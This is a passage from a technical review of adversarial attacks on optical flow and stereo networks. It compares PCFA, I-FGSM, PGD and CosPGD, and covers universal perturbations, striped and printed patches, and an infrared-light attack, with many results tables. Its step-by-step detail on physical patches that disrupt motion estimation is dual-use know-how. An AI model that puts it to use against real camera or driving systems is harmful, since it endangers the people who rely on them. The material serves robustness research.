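Cosine similarity has no gradient for a target of zero, so the attack using it left the flow unchanged. Its distance of 32.37 from the zero target is therefore the average length of RAFT's original flow vectors. With the AEE and the change of variables, PCFA removed 89% of this motion while changing the colours by little more than one intensity level on average. At ε₂ = 0.05, it erased almost all visible motion.

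The comparison favours the AEE as a loss because the AEE is also the score. Still, the squared error left more than twice the distance to the target that the AEE did. The change of variables helped both losses that worked. One likely reason is that it avoids clipping. A clipped colour value does not change when the perturbation changes slightly, so the optimiser gets no gradient from it.

With the reversed flow as the target, the attack starts 64.74 pixels from the target, twice the average length of the flow. Minimising the AEE with the change of variables reduced this distance to 18.84 pixels. Cosine similarity with clipping increased it to 129.44, twice the starting distance. That failed attack would still rank as the strongest if measured by the change from the initial flow, which was 81.35 pixels, compared with 47.99 for the AEE. Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute this large shift to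 the optimisation failing to converge.

### Results for individual frame pairs

PCFA reached similar distances on all five networks that Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked. They also tried a shared perturbation, adding the same pattern to both frames. The change of variables cannot handle this case, because one pattern would have to keep two different images valid, so these results all use clipping. The table gives the distance to zero flow at ε₂ = 0.005:

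| Perturbation | FlowNet2 | SpyNet | PWC-Net | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each frame | 3.22 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 3.76 | 3.59 |
| Shared by both frames | 4.16 | 5.84 | 3.82 | 5.35 | 4.78 |

The exception is PWC-Net, where the shared perturbation came closer to the target than the separate ones. An attacker who can perturb each frame separately can also use the same perturbation for both, so if the shared perturbation kept to the same limit, the best separate perturbations are at least as good. PCFA therefore probably did not find the best separate perturbations for PWC-Net.

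The penalty weight μ also affects the result. For the reversed flow on RAFT with clipping, the remaining distance was 22.48 pixels in an experiment with μ = 500,000 and 19.86 pixels in another with μ = 1 million. The other listed settings were the same. If both runs had found the strongest perturbation within the bound, the weight would have made no difference. PCFA is a strong attack, but its results are only a lower bound on the damage that a perturbation of this size can do.

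### PCFA against I-FGSM

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared PCFA with I-FGSM on the same five networks, with zero flow as the target and five perturbation sizes from 0.0005 to 0.05. Both attacks used the AEE as the loss. PCFA brought the predicted flow closer to the target on every network and at every size. The paper plots these results as curves without exact values, so the ranking of the two attacks is clearer than the size of the gap.

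Three differences between the attacks complicate this result. One is that PCFA used 8 to 20 times as many backward passes as I-FGSM. PCFA took 20 steps per frame pair, and according to Schmalfuss and colleagues each L-BFGS step needs 10 backward passes, or 200 in total. I-FGSM needs one pass per step and took 10 steps according to the paper, or 10 to 25 according to the supplement.

Agnihotri and colleagues timed PGD attacks on RAFT over the whole KITTI dataset. The attack took 5.90 minutes with 3 steps and 37.45 minutes with 40, or about 51 seconds for each additional step. Ten passes took about 12 minutes, and 200 would take nearly three hours at the same rate.

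More sign steps would have helped I-FGSM to some extent. When Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT with PGD at an L∞ budget of about 8/255, the distance to zero flow went down as follows:

| Steps | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | 20.7 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Distance from initial flow | 11.4 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 24.6 | 25.0 |

The distance fell by almost a third between 10 and 40 steps, but most of that drop came early. Even after 40 steps it was twice PCFA's 3.54, although the budget of 0.031 was about six times PCFA's bound. The two experiments used different RAFT weights and different KITTI frames, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but PGD would probably not have matched PCFA with extra passes alone. A step size of 0.01, nearly a third of the budget, may also have kept PGD from settling. Sign steps might get closer with step sizes that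 shrink during the attack, as in Auto-PGD.

The choice of norm also favoured PCFA. I-FGSM limited the largest change to any value, but the comparison plots both attacks against their L2 norm. Schmalfuss and colleagues set I-FGSM's L∞ limit equal to ε₂ and measured the resulting L2 norm, which is usually smaller than the limit. For example, if half the values change by 0.005 and the other half by 0.001, the L2 norm, measured as the root-mean-square change, is 0.0036. Plotting the measured norm corrects for this difference, but I-FGSM is still at a disadvantage because it has to treat all pixels nearly equally.

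A first-order calculation shows how large that disadvantage can be. For a gradient g with n entries, the gain of a sign perturbation, divided by the gain of the best L2 perturbation of the same L2 norm, is

‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

If the entries of g follow a normal distribution around zero, the ratio is about 0.80. If a tenth of the entries have equal size and the others are almost zero, it is about 0.32, because most of the sign step's L2 norm comes from changes to pixels that barely affect the loss. Under an L∞ limit the sign step is better, so ranking the attacks by their largest change to any value could reduce or reverse PCFA's lead.

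The third complication is that the supplement is inconsistent about how I-FGSM kept colours in range. It lists the change of variables for this comparison but clipping for another experiment. If I-FGSM took its sign steps in w, near-white pixels would have moved much less than grey ones, so the result would not have been the usual sign perturbation. The description of the code by Schmalfuss and colleagues does not list the change of variables among the options for I-FGSM, so the entry may be a mistake.

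### Large perturbations

At perturbation sizes of 0.01 and above, I-FGSM moved the flow about as far from its initial value as PCFA did, but it did not bring the flow as close to zero.

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that I-FGSM disturbs the flow in an untargeted way. PCFA had nearly reached zero flow at these sizes, so a larger perturbation could not add much distance from the initial flow. PCFA is clearly better if the attacker wants a particular flow field. But Schmalfuss and colleagues define robustness by the distance from the initial flow, and by that measure I-FGSM gave a similar result at large sizes with far fewer backward passes. At ε₂ = 0.005, the size in their main robustness tests, the networks looked less robust under PCFA than under I-FGSM.

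Sign steps do not necessarily miss the target. In the PGD results above, the two distances add up to between 32.1 and 32.7 pixels at every number of steps, as one would expect if the flow moved almost straight towards zero. The I-FGSM attack in the PCFA comparison may therefore have missed the target because of a problem specific to that version.

### How I-FGSM limits its perturbation

Schmalfuss and colleagues state that FGSM and I-FGSM stay within their budget ε by limiting the number of steps. With a step size of τ, an attack can take at most ε/τ steps, rounded down, so the perturbation cannot exceed ε. They point out that such an attack stops when it reaches the bound and cannot search for a better perturbation near it.

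This criticism does not apply to I-FGSM as Kurakin and colleagues defined it. Their method clips every value to within ε of the clean image after each step, so it can take more steps than it needs to reach the bound.

The statement seems to describe the version that Schmalfuss and colleagues tested. Their formula for I-FGSM uses N steps of size ε/N without a projection. The instructions for their published code list a number of steps and a step size for the I-FGSM script, but no separate budget. The example values are 20 steps of 0.00025, which add up to 0.005.

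Such an attack can use the full budget only on colour values whose gradient never changes sign. For the other values, it depends heavily on the gradients from early steps, when the flow is still far from the target.

The comparison therefore shows that PCFA beats a short I-FGSM attack that makes no corrections near the bound, but not by how much PCFA would beat a long attack with projection.

### CosPGD against PCFA

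Agnihotri and colleagues later compared PCFA with an L2-bounded version of their own attack, CosPGD, which weights each pixel's loss. They tested four networks with two targets on KITTI 2015, Sintel clean and Sintel final, running each attack for 20 steps and averaging the results over three random seeds. The two attacks performed almost identically and, in all 24 combinations of network, target and data, differed by at most 0.24 pixels in either distance to the target or distance from the initial flow.

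The reported distances are puzzling. For RAFT on KITTI with zero flow as the target, the distance to the target is listed as 29.09 pixels for CosPGD and 29.17 for PCFA. In the original PCFA experiment, it was 3.54. A value near 29 resembles what PCFA achieves with a universal perturbation, which is computed for many frame pairs, but Agnihotri and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image.

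The most likely explanation is that the labels of the two distances are swapped. The table below compares PCFA's results on RAFT, in pixels:

| PCFA result on RAFT, KITTI | Zero flow | Reversed flow |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-specific, distance to target (Schmalfuss and colleagues) | 3.54 | 18.84 |
| Frame-specific, distance from initial flow (Schmalfuss and colleagues) | 29.31 | 47.99 |
| Universal, distance to target (Schmalfuss and colleagues) | 28.88 | 61.04 |
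| Labelled as distance to target (Agnihotri and colleagues) | 29.17 | 48.93 |
| Labelled as distance from initial flow (Agnihotri and colleagues) | 3.63 | 17.81 |

With the labels exchanged, all four values from the later paper are close to the original frame-specific ones. A universal perturbation would explain the 29.17 for zero flow but not the 48.93 for reversed flow. The results for the other networks are also consistent with a swap. For SpyNet and zero flow, the column labelled as distance to the target contains 9.01 for PCFA. This is close to the 9.61 given with the PCFA code as the distance from the initial flow, while the universal distance to the target is above 14. The swap is an inference from these numbers, and Agnihotri and colleagues do not mention one. It would not change their conclusion, because it would affect both attacks in the same way.

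It is less clear what the near tie between CosPGD and PCFA means for sign steps. Agnihotri and colleagues define the L2 version of CosPGD by projecting the perturbation onto an L2 ball, and their printed update formula for both norms takes the sign of the gradient. If they used this formula here, with one backward pass per step, then CosPGD performed about as well as PCFA with a tenth of the backward passes, and L-BFGS would have no advantage.

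However, they also write that both attacks used the settings of the PCFA paper, including its change of variables. They may have put CosPGD's weighted loss into PCFA's procedure and kept L-BFGS as the optimiser, in which case the experiment compares two losses and contains no sign steps. The results support this reading, since two very different optimisers would be unlikely to give results within a quarter of a pixel of each other on every network, dataset and target. With L∞-bounded sign steps, even with a budget of 8/255, CosPGD was still 4.8 pixels from zero flow on RAFT after 40 steps. In the comparison with PCFA, it apparently came within 3.75 pixels after 20 steps. If the bound there was PCFA's usual 0.005, plain sign steps are unlikely to explain that improvement.

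If both attacks did use L-BFGS, their tie means that CosPGD's weights made almost no difference in PCFA's setting, although they clearly helped L∞-bounded sign steps. The weights may mainly correct a weakness of fixed-size steps, which keep disturbing pixels that have nearly reached the target. An optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature would need this correction less.

### What a fair comparison would require

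To isolate the effect of the optimiser, both attacks would have to use the same network weights, frames, target, loss, norm and number of backward passes. With PCFA's usual 20 steps, that means 200 passes for each attack. I-FGSM would need a projection and a shrinking step size to make use of the additional passes.

Under an L2 bound, the natural opponent for PCFA is PGD with the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its sign, since the sign step is the best first-order step only for L∞. A test of sign steps themselves should use an L∞ bound for both attacks. PCFA's change of variables could be adapted to this. With ε = 0.02, a colour value of 0.99 may lie anywhere between 0.97 and 1, and the attack could compute it as

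x′ = 0.985 + 0.015 · tanh(w)

Every value of w then satisfies both the budget and the colour range, so L-BFGS could minimise the AEE without a penalty or a weight μ. Recording both distances after every 10 passes would show whether constrained optimisation finds stronger perturbations than sign steps or only gains its advantage after many passes.

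## Perturbations that must work on frames the attacker has not seen

A perturbation optimised for one frame pair is of little use against a running camera. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, but ten PGD steps on RAFT took a few seconds per frame pair in Agnihotri and colleagues' timings. An attacker who cannot record the frames and alter them later must prepare the perturbation in advance. Researchers have tried universal perturbations, which add one faint pattern to every frame, and patches, which cover a small area but can have any colours.

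### One pattern for many frame pairs

A universal perturbation minimises an average over many frame pairs:

minimise over δ₁, δ₂: E[ L(f(I₁ + δ₁, I₂ + δ₂), target) ], with δ₁ and δ₂ within the budget

Here δ₁ and δ₂ stay the same while the frames I₁ and I₂ change, and the loss gradient for a colour value can have different signs on different frame pairs. Suppose the gradients for one colour value on four frame pairs are 3, −2, 1 and −1.5. Four separate perturbations can each match the sign of their own gradient, for a total gain of 7.5 per unit of change. A shared perturbation must use the same sign on all four pairs, which reduces the total gain to 0.5.

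Classifiers are vulnerable even to perturbations that must work on images the attacker has not seen. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), a pattern computed on the ImageNet classifier VGG-19 fooled every other tested architecture on more than 53% of the images.

Schrodi and colleagues and Schmalfuss and colleagues both looked for universal perturbations on flow networks, and came to different conclusions. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

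| | Schrodi and colleagues | Schmalfuss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | L∞ norm of 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 or 0.5 | Root-mean-square change of 0.005 |
| Optimiser | I-FGSM, five steps of 0.002 | PCFA, one L-BFGS step per batch of four pairs, 25 epochs |
| Pattern | Separate for each frame | Shared by both frames |
| Test frames | KITTI 2015 training scenes | KITTI 2015 and Sintel test frames |
| Score | Distance to ground truth | Distance from initial flow |

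Schrodi and colleagues attacked Robust FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT. The error hardly rose at small perturbation budgets and became severe only at large ones, where the perturbation is plainly visible. They concluded that flow networks are robust as long as the attacker has no access to the image stream.

PCFA computed a universal perturbation for RAFT from the training frames of each dataset. On frames the attacker had not seen, the perturbation shifted RAFT's flow by an average of 3.52 pixels for KITTI and 8.44 pixels for Sintel.

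The budget does not explain the difference, because a sign perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.02 can have a root-mean-square change of nearly 0.02, four times PCFA's limit. The optimiser may explain part of it. PCFA runs for 25 epochs over 200 KITTI training scenes with ten backward passes per step, or about 12,500 passes in total, each on four frame pairs.

The score probably matters too. Without fine-tuning on KITTI, RAFT has an error of 5.86 pixels on Schrodi and colleagues' clean frames. If an attack shifted every vector by 3.52 pixels at right angles to an existing error of that size, the distance to ground truth would be

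√(5.86² + 3.52²) = 6.84

which is an increase of only 1 pixel. In a plot that also has to show severe damage at ε = 0.5, such an increase is easy to overlook.

The two results are therefore compatible on KITTI. Schmalfuss and colleagues also found universal perturbations to be much weaker than frame-specific ones. With zero flow as the target, frame-specific perturbations removed 88% of the motion that RAFT predicts on the KITTI test frames. The better of two universal perturbations removed only 12%, reducing the predicted motion from 32.37 to 28.53 pixels.

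The Sintel result is harder to reconcile with the claim that a private image stream is enough protection. A shift of 8.44 pixels is about three times RAFT's benchmark error on the final version of Sintel. GMA's flow shifted by 7.22 pixels, FlowNet2's and PWC-Net's by a little over 3, and SpyNet's by about 2. Schrodi and colleagues tested only on KITTI.

Most of the loss in strength seems to come from sharing one perturbation among many frames, and little from the frames being new. The perturbation that left the flow 28.53 pixels from the target was optimised on the test frames. By the triangle inequality, it shifted the flow by at least 32.37 − 28.53 = 3.84 pixels. The perturbation optimised on the training frames shifted the flow by 3.52 pixels on the same test frames.

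On all five networks and with both targets (zero and reversed flow), a universal pattern shared by the two frames came closer to the target than separate patterns did, as had happened with the frame-specific perturbations for PWC-Net. PCFA had therefore again missed the strongest perturbations. The cause is unclear, but Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that separate patterns overfit to the current batch of four frame pairs, while a shared pattern overfits less because it has to suit both frames.

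### Universal perturbations for stereo networks

Stereo networks, which also match two images, were far more vulnerable. *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets* (Berger, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) used one pair of patterns for all stereo pairs, with an L∞ budget of 0.02. Its update clips each gradient entry to a small range, so large entries all count equally, as in a sign step, and tiny ones count for less.

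The patterns were optimised on KITTI video and tested on KITTI 2015. The share of pixels with a wrong disparity rose from 1.47% to 48.43% for AANet, from 1.28% to 52.74% for DeepPruner and from 4.25% to 87.72% for PSMNet. Random noise of the same size had little effect. The attack was much weaker at a perturbation budget of 0.005, with 7.62% wrong pixels for AANet, and had almost no effect at 0.002.

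"Stereopagnosia" had found that a perturbation computed for one stereo pair is weak on the next, whereas this perturbation was computed to work across a whole dataset.

Berger and colleagues also made the patterns more general by optimising a tile of 64 by 64 pixels and repeating it over the image. A frame of 256 by 640 pixels holds 40 copies, and the attack averages the gradient over all of them, so the tile's effect cannot depend on the road being at the bottom and the sky at the top. On KITTI, the tile and a full-size pattern were the most effective of the sizes tested. On FlyingThings3D, a dataset of rendered flying objects, the tile did better than the full-size pattern, with 46.14% wrong pixels for AANet compared with 36.09%.

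The patterns also transferred between architectures. The one made for AANet produced 52.66% wrong pixels on DeepPruner and 61.66% on PSMNet.

The damage was greatest where the image had little texture. The networks got 72.96% of sky pixels and 58.52% of vegetation pixels wrong, but only 16.82% of car pixels. Berger and colleagues conjecture that uniform regions contain too little information for a unique match, so a faint added pattern can determine the match. Schrodi and colleagues similarly found that their universal perturbations harmed flow networks most in frames with dark, uniform areas such as shadows, or with fast camera motion.

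Stereo matching is a simpler task than optical flow, so these results do not carry over directly. But they make it hard to argue that matching networks in general are safe from universal perturbations.

### Transfer between flow networks

A black-box attacker has neither the frames nor the weights. Schmalfuss and colleagues simulated this by applying each universal perturbation to all five networks. In the table below, each row is one perturbation and each column is one network under attack. The values are the average shifts from the initial flow on KITTI, in pixels:

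| Perturbation | Effect on FlowNet2 | Effect on SpyNet | Effect on PWC-Net | Effect on RAFT | Effect on GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for FlowNet2 | 3.29 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| Made for SpyNet | 2.69 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.87 | 2.14 |
| Made for PWC-Net | 2.22 | 0.57 | 2.99 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| Made for RAFT | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| Made for GMA | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.19 | 3.81 |

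The perturbation made for SpyNet shifted every network's flow by about 2 pixels. RAFT and GMA have nearly the same design, and as expected, the perturbation made for each worked well on the other. Both had much less effect on the other three networks. GMA was slightly more sensitive to RAFT's perturbation than to its own. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that the transferable patterns act on general features, while the finer patterns made for RAFT and GMA exploit something specific to those two.

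On Sintel the network under attack mattered more than the network used to make the perturbation:

| Perturbation | Effect on FlowNet2 | Effect on SpyNet | Effect on PWC-Net | Effect on RAFT | Effect on GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for FlowNet2 | 3.11 | 0.99 | 2.28 | 7.78 | 6.77 |
| Made for SpyNet | 2.54 | 2.05 | 2.25 | 6.79 | 5.72 |
| Made for PWC-Net | 2.47 | 0.87 | 3.38 | 6.86 | 5.79 |
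| Made for RAFT | 1.35 | 0.79 | 1.22 | 8.44 | 7.28 |
| Made for GMA | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 8.18 | 7.22 |

An attacker who had only SpyNet, the smallest and oldest of these designs apart from the FlowNets, would reach 80% of the white-box effect on RAFT. These comparisons don't include random noise of the same size, so some of RAFT's large shifts on Sintel could come from sensitivity to any change in the frames. On KITTI, noise barely affected RAFT in Oskouie and colleagues' experiment.

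### Ranjan and colleagues' patch

The first attack on optical flow was already universal. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues optimised a circular patch to work on any frame, at any position. They pasted it at the same place in both frames, as if it were fixed relative to the camera, and minimised the cosine similarity between the flow predicted with and without the patch, averaged over frame pairs, positions, rotations of up to 10 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%. Because the network's own prediction serves as the reference, they could use about 32,000 KITTI frames without ground truth. They used ordinary gradient descent, since a patch has no limit on the change at each pixel and there is therefore less reason to take the sign of the gradient.

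They tested the patch at random positions in KITTI 2015 scenes of 384 by 1280 pixels. The average errors, in pixels, were:

| Network | No patch | 25 px wide (0.1% of the image) | 102 px (2.1%) | 153 px (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
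| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

Back2Future is similar to PWC-Net but was trained without ground-truth flow. On FlowNetC, even the smallest patch doubled the error and affected the flow far beyond the patch. A patch covering about 0.5% of the image could alter the flow in up to half of the image.

For a black-box test, the same researchers jointly optimised one patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net and moved it between frames as if it belonged to the scene. The patch raised the error of FlowNetC, which was not used in the optimisation, from 14.56 to 86.12 pixels. PWC-Net's error stayed at about 11 pixels, even though the patch had been optimised against it. LDOF and EpicFlow, two classical methods that do not use neural networks to estimate flow, were almost unaffected.

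They also printed this patch, placed it in a room and filmed it. FlowNetC's flow estimates broke down whether the camera was still or moving, and recovered when a person covered the patch. FlowNet2 was easier to disturb when the camera moved. The demonstration has no error measurements, since nobody knows the true flow of the video.

Ranjan and colleagues noticed that the two vulnerable networks were encoder-decoders, which shrink the image to a coarse representation and then enlarge it to produce the flow. The three resistant networks were spatial pyramids, which work from coarse to fine. The researchers fed each network the same image of random noise twice, so that the true flow was zero everywhere. The average strength of FlowNetC's output was 0.1 without a patch and 78.6 with one. The patch raised the average output strength of one decoder layer to about 3,000. PWC-Net predicted large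 motions at its coarse levels with or without the patch, but corrected them at the finer ones. The researchers concluded that the decoder amplifies the disturbance, while the pyramid lets the network recover.

### A mistake in the colour scaling

Part of this pattern was an artefact. Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the colours to the range from −1 to 1 before passing them to FlowNetC and FlowNet2. Those networks had learned from colours between 0 and 1 with the average colour subtracted. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the attack with both kinds of scaling, this time at the most damaging position in each frame:

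| Network and scaling | No patch | 102 px | 153 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, wrong scaling | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, correct scaling | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, wrong scaling | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2, correct scaling | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

FlowNetC remained highly vulnerable, but FlowNet2 no longer was, at least to an optimised patch. This left only FlowNetC to support the explanation that the vulnerability comes from encoder-decoder design.

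FlowNetS is a counterexample. It is closely related to FlowNetC and is also an encoder-decoder without a pyramid, but its error rose only from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels under a 102-pixel patch. The main difference is that FlowNetS has no correlation layer.

### Tracing the failure to the correlation layer

Schrodi and colleagues tested the correlation layer by repairing FlowNetC one part at a time. They first pasted a harmless patch of random noise into the frames and saved the output of each layer. They then pasted an adversarial patch at the same place, ran the network again, and replaced the output of one layer with the saved version. With nothing replaced, the average error was 25.95 pixels. The results of the replacements were:

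| Part restored | Error |
|---|---|
| Encoder output before the correlation layer | 11.31 |
| Output of the correlation layer | 12.67 |
| Connection that bypasses the correlation layer | 28.36 |

Restoring the correlation output removed almost all of the damage. Restoring the encoder output did too, as expected, because the correlation layer computes its values from that output. Restoring the bypass, which carries features of the first frame around the correlation layer, did not help at all, so the harmful signal must pass through the comparison of the two frames.

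The features showed the same thing. The statistical distance between attacked and clean features was 0.246 before the correlation layer and 3.331 after it. In PWC-Net and RAFT, which also have correlation layers, the distance was similar before and after the layer.

The optimised patches contained patterns that repeat. Schrodi and colleagues therefore drew a patch by hand, a disc of fine black and white vertical stripes, without computing any gradient or even running a network. At 102 pixels wide and in the worst position, it raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 to 46.12 pixels. At 153 pixels it did as much damage as the optimised patch:

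| Network | No patch | Optimised, 102 px | Striped, 102 px | Optimised, 153 px | Striped, 153 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 | 51.99 | 52.27 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 | 17.92 | 22.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 | 13.36 | 24.35 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 27.46 | 25.84 | 26.62 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 | 17.70 | 16.26 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 | 9.01 | 8.96 |

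The stripes did more harm than the optimised patch on FlowNetS and FlowNet2, so the optimisation missed stronger patches, and FlowNet2 is less resistant than it appeared in the corrected experiment. But the large errors occur only at unfavourable positions. At a typical position, the 102-pixel stripes raised FlowNet2's error by 2 pixels and FlowNetC's by 12.

Fine stripes worked better than broad ones, strong contrast better than weak, and vertical or horizontal stripes better than diagonal ones. Other colour pairs also worked, though some less well.

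### The aperture problem

Stripes cause errors in FlowNetC because they look the same in many places. Someone who watches a striped surface through a small hole, or aperture, cannot tell how it moves, because motion along the stripes is invisible and a shift of one full stripe leaves the view unchanged. This is the aperture problem of classical motion estimation. People experience it when they watch a turning barber's pole, whose stripes seem to climb although the surface moves sideways.

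For a flow network, the hole is the receptive field, the part of the image that influences one feature vector. Before FlowNetC's correlation layer, the receptive field is 31 by 31 pixels. In a disc 102 pixels wide, every position within about 30 pixels of the centre therefore sees nothing but stripes. If the stripes are fine, all these positions can have almost the same feature vector, say (1, 0). The inner product of any two of them is then 1:

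| Offset from the true match | Ordinary texture | Inside the striped patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 step | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 steps | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 steps | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The values for ordinary texture are invented, but they show the single peak that the later layers normally receive. Inside the patch, the correct offset scores no higher than the others. The decoder then spreads this broad block of high values to the surroundings, where it can outweigh the correct matches. The error therefore starts before the decoder, which amplifies it, as Ranjan and colleagues said. Contrast may matter because the inner product is not normalised. If stronger contrast doubles the length of both vectors, their inner product quadruples.

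If this explanation is right, a network with a wider receptive field should resist the patch. Schrodi and colleagues built versions of FlowNetC with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels, and the worst-case error fell as the receptive field grew. The error of the widest version, Robust FlowNetC, rose from 9.95 to 13.08 pixels with the 102-pixel striped patch and to 13.64 with the 153-pixel one. Its square receptive field fits inside the 153-pixel disc only when almost exactly centred, so at nearly every position it includes something besides stripes. RAFT's receptive field is 106 pixels, and PWC-Net's is 631 at its first correlation layer.

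RAFT's better training procedure also lowered Robust FlowNetC's error on clean frames. The striped patch uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain the network's resistance to it.

Widening FlowNetC's view by spacing out the inputs of each convolution, instead of adding layers, also made it more resistant to the patch. But with the widest spacing, the error was 18.81 pixels even without a patch, so the network was already too inaccurate for a patch to make it much worse.

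The reverse experiment gave a more qualified result. Schrodi and colleagues gave RAFT the encoder of FlowNetC and trained it again. They also tried removing the context encoder, a separate part of RAFT that passes features of the first frame directly to the recurrent unit. With 102-pixel stripes in the worst position, the errors were:

| Version of RAFT | No patch | Striped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.86 | 8.69 |
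| Without context encoder | 6.88 | 10.09 |
| With FlowNetC's encoder | 5.84 | 10.50 |
| With FlowNetC's encoder, without context encoder | 6.33 | 19.12 |

Giving RAFT FlowNetC's encoder made it only slightly more vulnerable. The large errors appeared when RAFT also lost its second source of information about the image. Even then, the patch added 13 pixels of error, compared with 35 on FlowNetC, so RAFT's repeated updates or its comparison of all positions probably offered some protection.

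A classifier cannot fail this way because it does not search a second image for matching points. To fool a classifier, a patch must contain features that count as evidence for a wrong label. The striped patch instead provides equally strong evidence for many motions, including the correct one, zero. Schrodi and colleagues therefore regard it as a hard matching problem more than an adversarial attack in the usual sense. Because the patch relies on this ambiguity, they could design it without access to any network's weights.

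Ambiguity explains whole-frame perturbations less fully. The universal perturbations for Robust FlowNetC and PWC-Net contained visible repeating patterns, and uniform regions were affected most in both flow and stereo. But a wide receptive field did not protect Robust FlowNetC from frame-specific I-FGSM, which can alter the features of each match individually and does not need an ambiguous scene.

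### Patches on newer networks

The weakness to patches has largely disappeared from newer designs. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, mainly studied defences that find and remove patches, but they also attacked seven undefended networks. They optimised patches 100 pixels wide with both I-FGSM and ordinary gradient descent and kept the most damaging settings for each network. The average shift of the flow outside the patch on KITTI was:

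| FlowNetC | PWC-Net | Robust FlowNetC | SpyNet | FlowFormer | GMA | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.74 | 2.17 | 1.78 | 1.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

FlowFormer, a transformer that still uses a cost volume, recognised the patch as a static object and correctly estimated the motion around it, as did GMA and RAFT. All three had errors of only about 0.6 pixels on clean frames, which suggests that they had been fine-tuned on these KITTI scenes and may have been unusually stable there.

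A network that resists patches may still be vulnerable to faint patterns over the whole frame. Schmalfuss and colleagues compared the two attacks on frames not used in the optimisation. A 102-pixel patch shifted RAFT's flow by 0.76 pixels, while the universal PCFA perturbation shifted it by 3.52. PCFA was also stronger on FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWC-Net and GMA. The comparison did not include FlowNetC, the only network that patches severely disrupt.

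It is difficult to give the two attacks equal budgets. Schmalfuss and colleagues estimate that a patch changes the colours it covers by 3% to 30% of the colour range. Since it covers about 1.75% of a KITTI frame, its root-mean-square change over the whole frame is

√0.0175 × 3% ≈ 0.4% to √0.0175 × 30% ≈ 4%

PCFA's limit of 0.5% is near the lower end of this range, so a larger budget does not explain its advantage. The advantage comes at least partly from having fewer constraints, because PCFA's pattern can cover the whole frame and always stays in the same place, while the patch has to work at any position.

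### An attack with infrared lights

*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack in which nine infrared lights attached to a moving object change brightness from frame to frame. The lights are invisible to people but visible to cameras without an infrared filter. The changes are mainly meant to violate brightness constancy, the assumption that a point looks the same in both frames. Because no gradient is available through real lights and a real camera, a genetic algorithm searches for good brightness settings. A small network then learns to produce them in real time.

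You and colleagues claim that this attack can hide a moving object from RAFT and PWC-Net under varied conditions. They tested it indoors on a plastic plate that moved along a track at 6 to 33 centimetres per second, with the camera 30 to 120 centimetres away. They did not report the end-point error or compare the attack with another method. One of their two scores measures how blank the flow field is, with 1 meaning no visible motion. For RAFT with 15 updates, this score was 0.814 without the attack and 0.912 with it. The effect is modest, and the tests do not show whether it would hold at the distances and speeds of real traffic.

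## Ranking and defending flow networks

Attacks can also be used to compare networks. Under the same attack, the network whose predicted flow changes least is the most stable. This ranking is useful only if it stays roughly the same across different attacks.

### Accuracy and stability

The PCFA paper was the first to rank flow networks jointly by accuracy and by how far an attack moved their flow from the initial prediction. RAFT and GMA were accurate but easy to disturb, SpyNet was inaccurate but stable, and FlowNet2 was in the middle on both measures. On KITTI, with zero flow as the target, PCFA moved RAFT's flow by 29.31 pixels and SpyNet's by 9.61.

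Part of this gap comes from the choice of target. A zero-flow attack mainly erases predicted motion, so it can change the output more when a network predicts larger motion. RAFT's flow vectors averaged 32.37 pixels in length before the attack. SpyNet's attacked flow was about 4.5 pixels from zero, so its original vectors must have averaged roughly 14 pixels. PCFA removed about 90% of RAFT's motion and about two thirds of SpyNet's. SpyNet still resists the attack better, but by much less than the threefold difference in pixels suggests.

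A later comparison on the Sintel training frames adds the transformer FlowFormer and Robust FlowNetC, the version of FlowNetC with a wider receptive field. It comes from Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, which introduced an attack with artificial snow. The values are distances from the initial flow in pixels, and all three attacks aim at zero flow:

| Change to the frames | FlowNet2 | Robust FlowNetC | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
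|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.58 | 13.69 | 5.07 | 11.07 | 11.40 | 12.35 |
| PCFA | 11.77 | 13.82 | 7.83 | 12.96 | 12.83 | 14.68 |
| Random snow | 11.95 | 10.29 | 6.75 | 5.03 | 4.14 | 3.27 |
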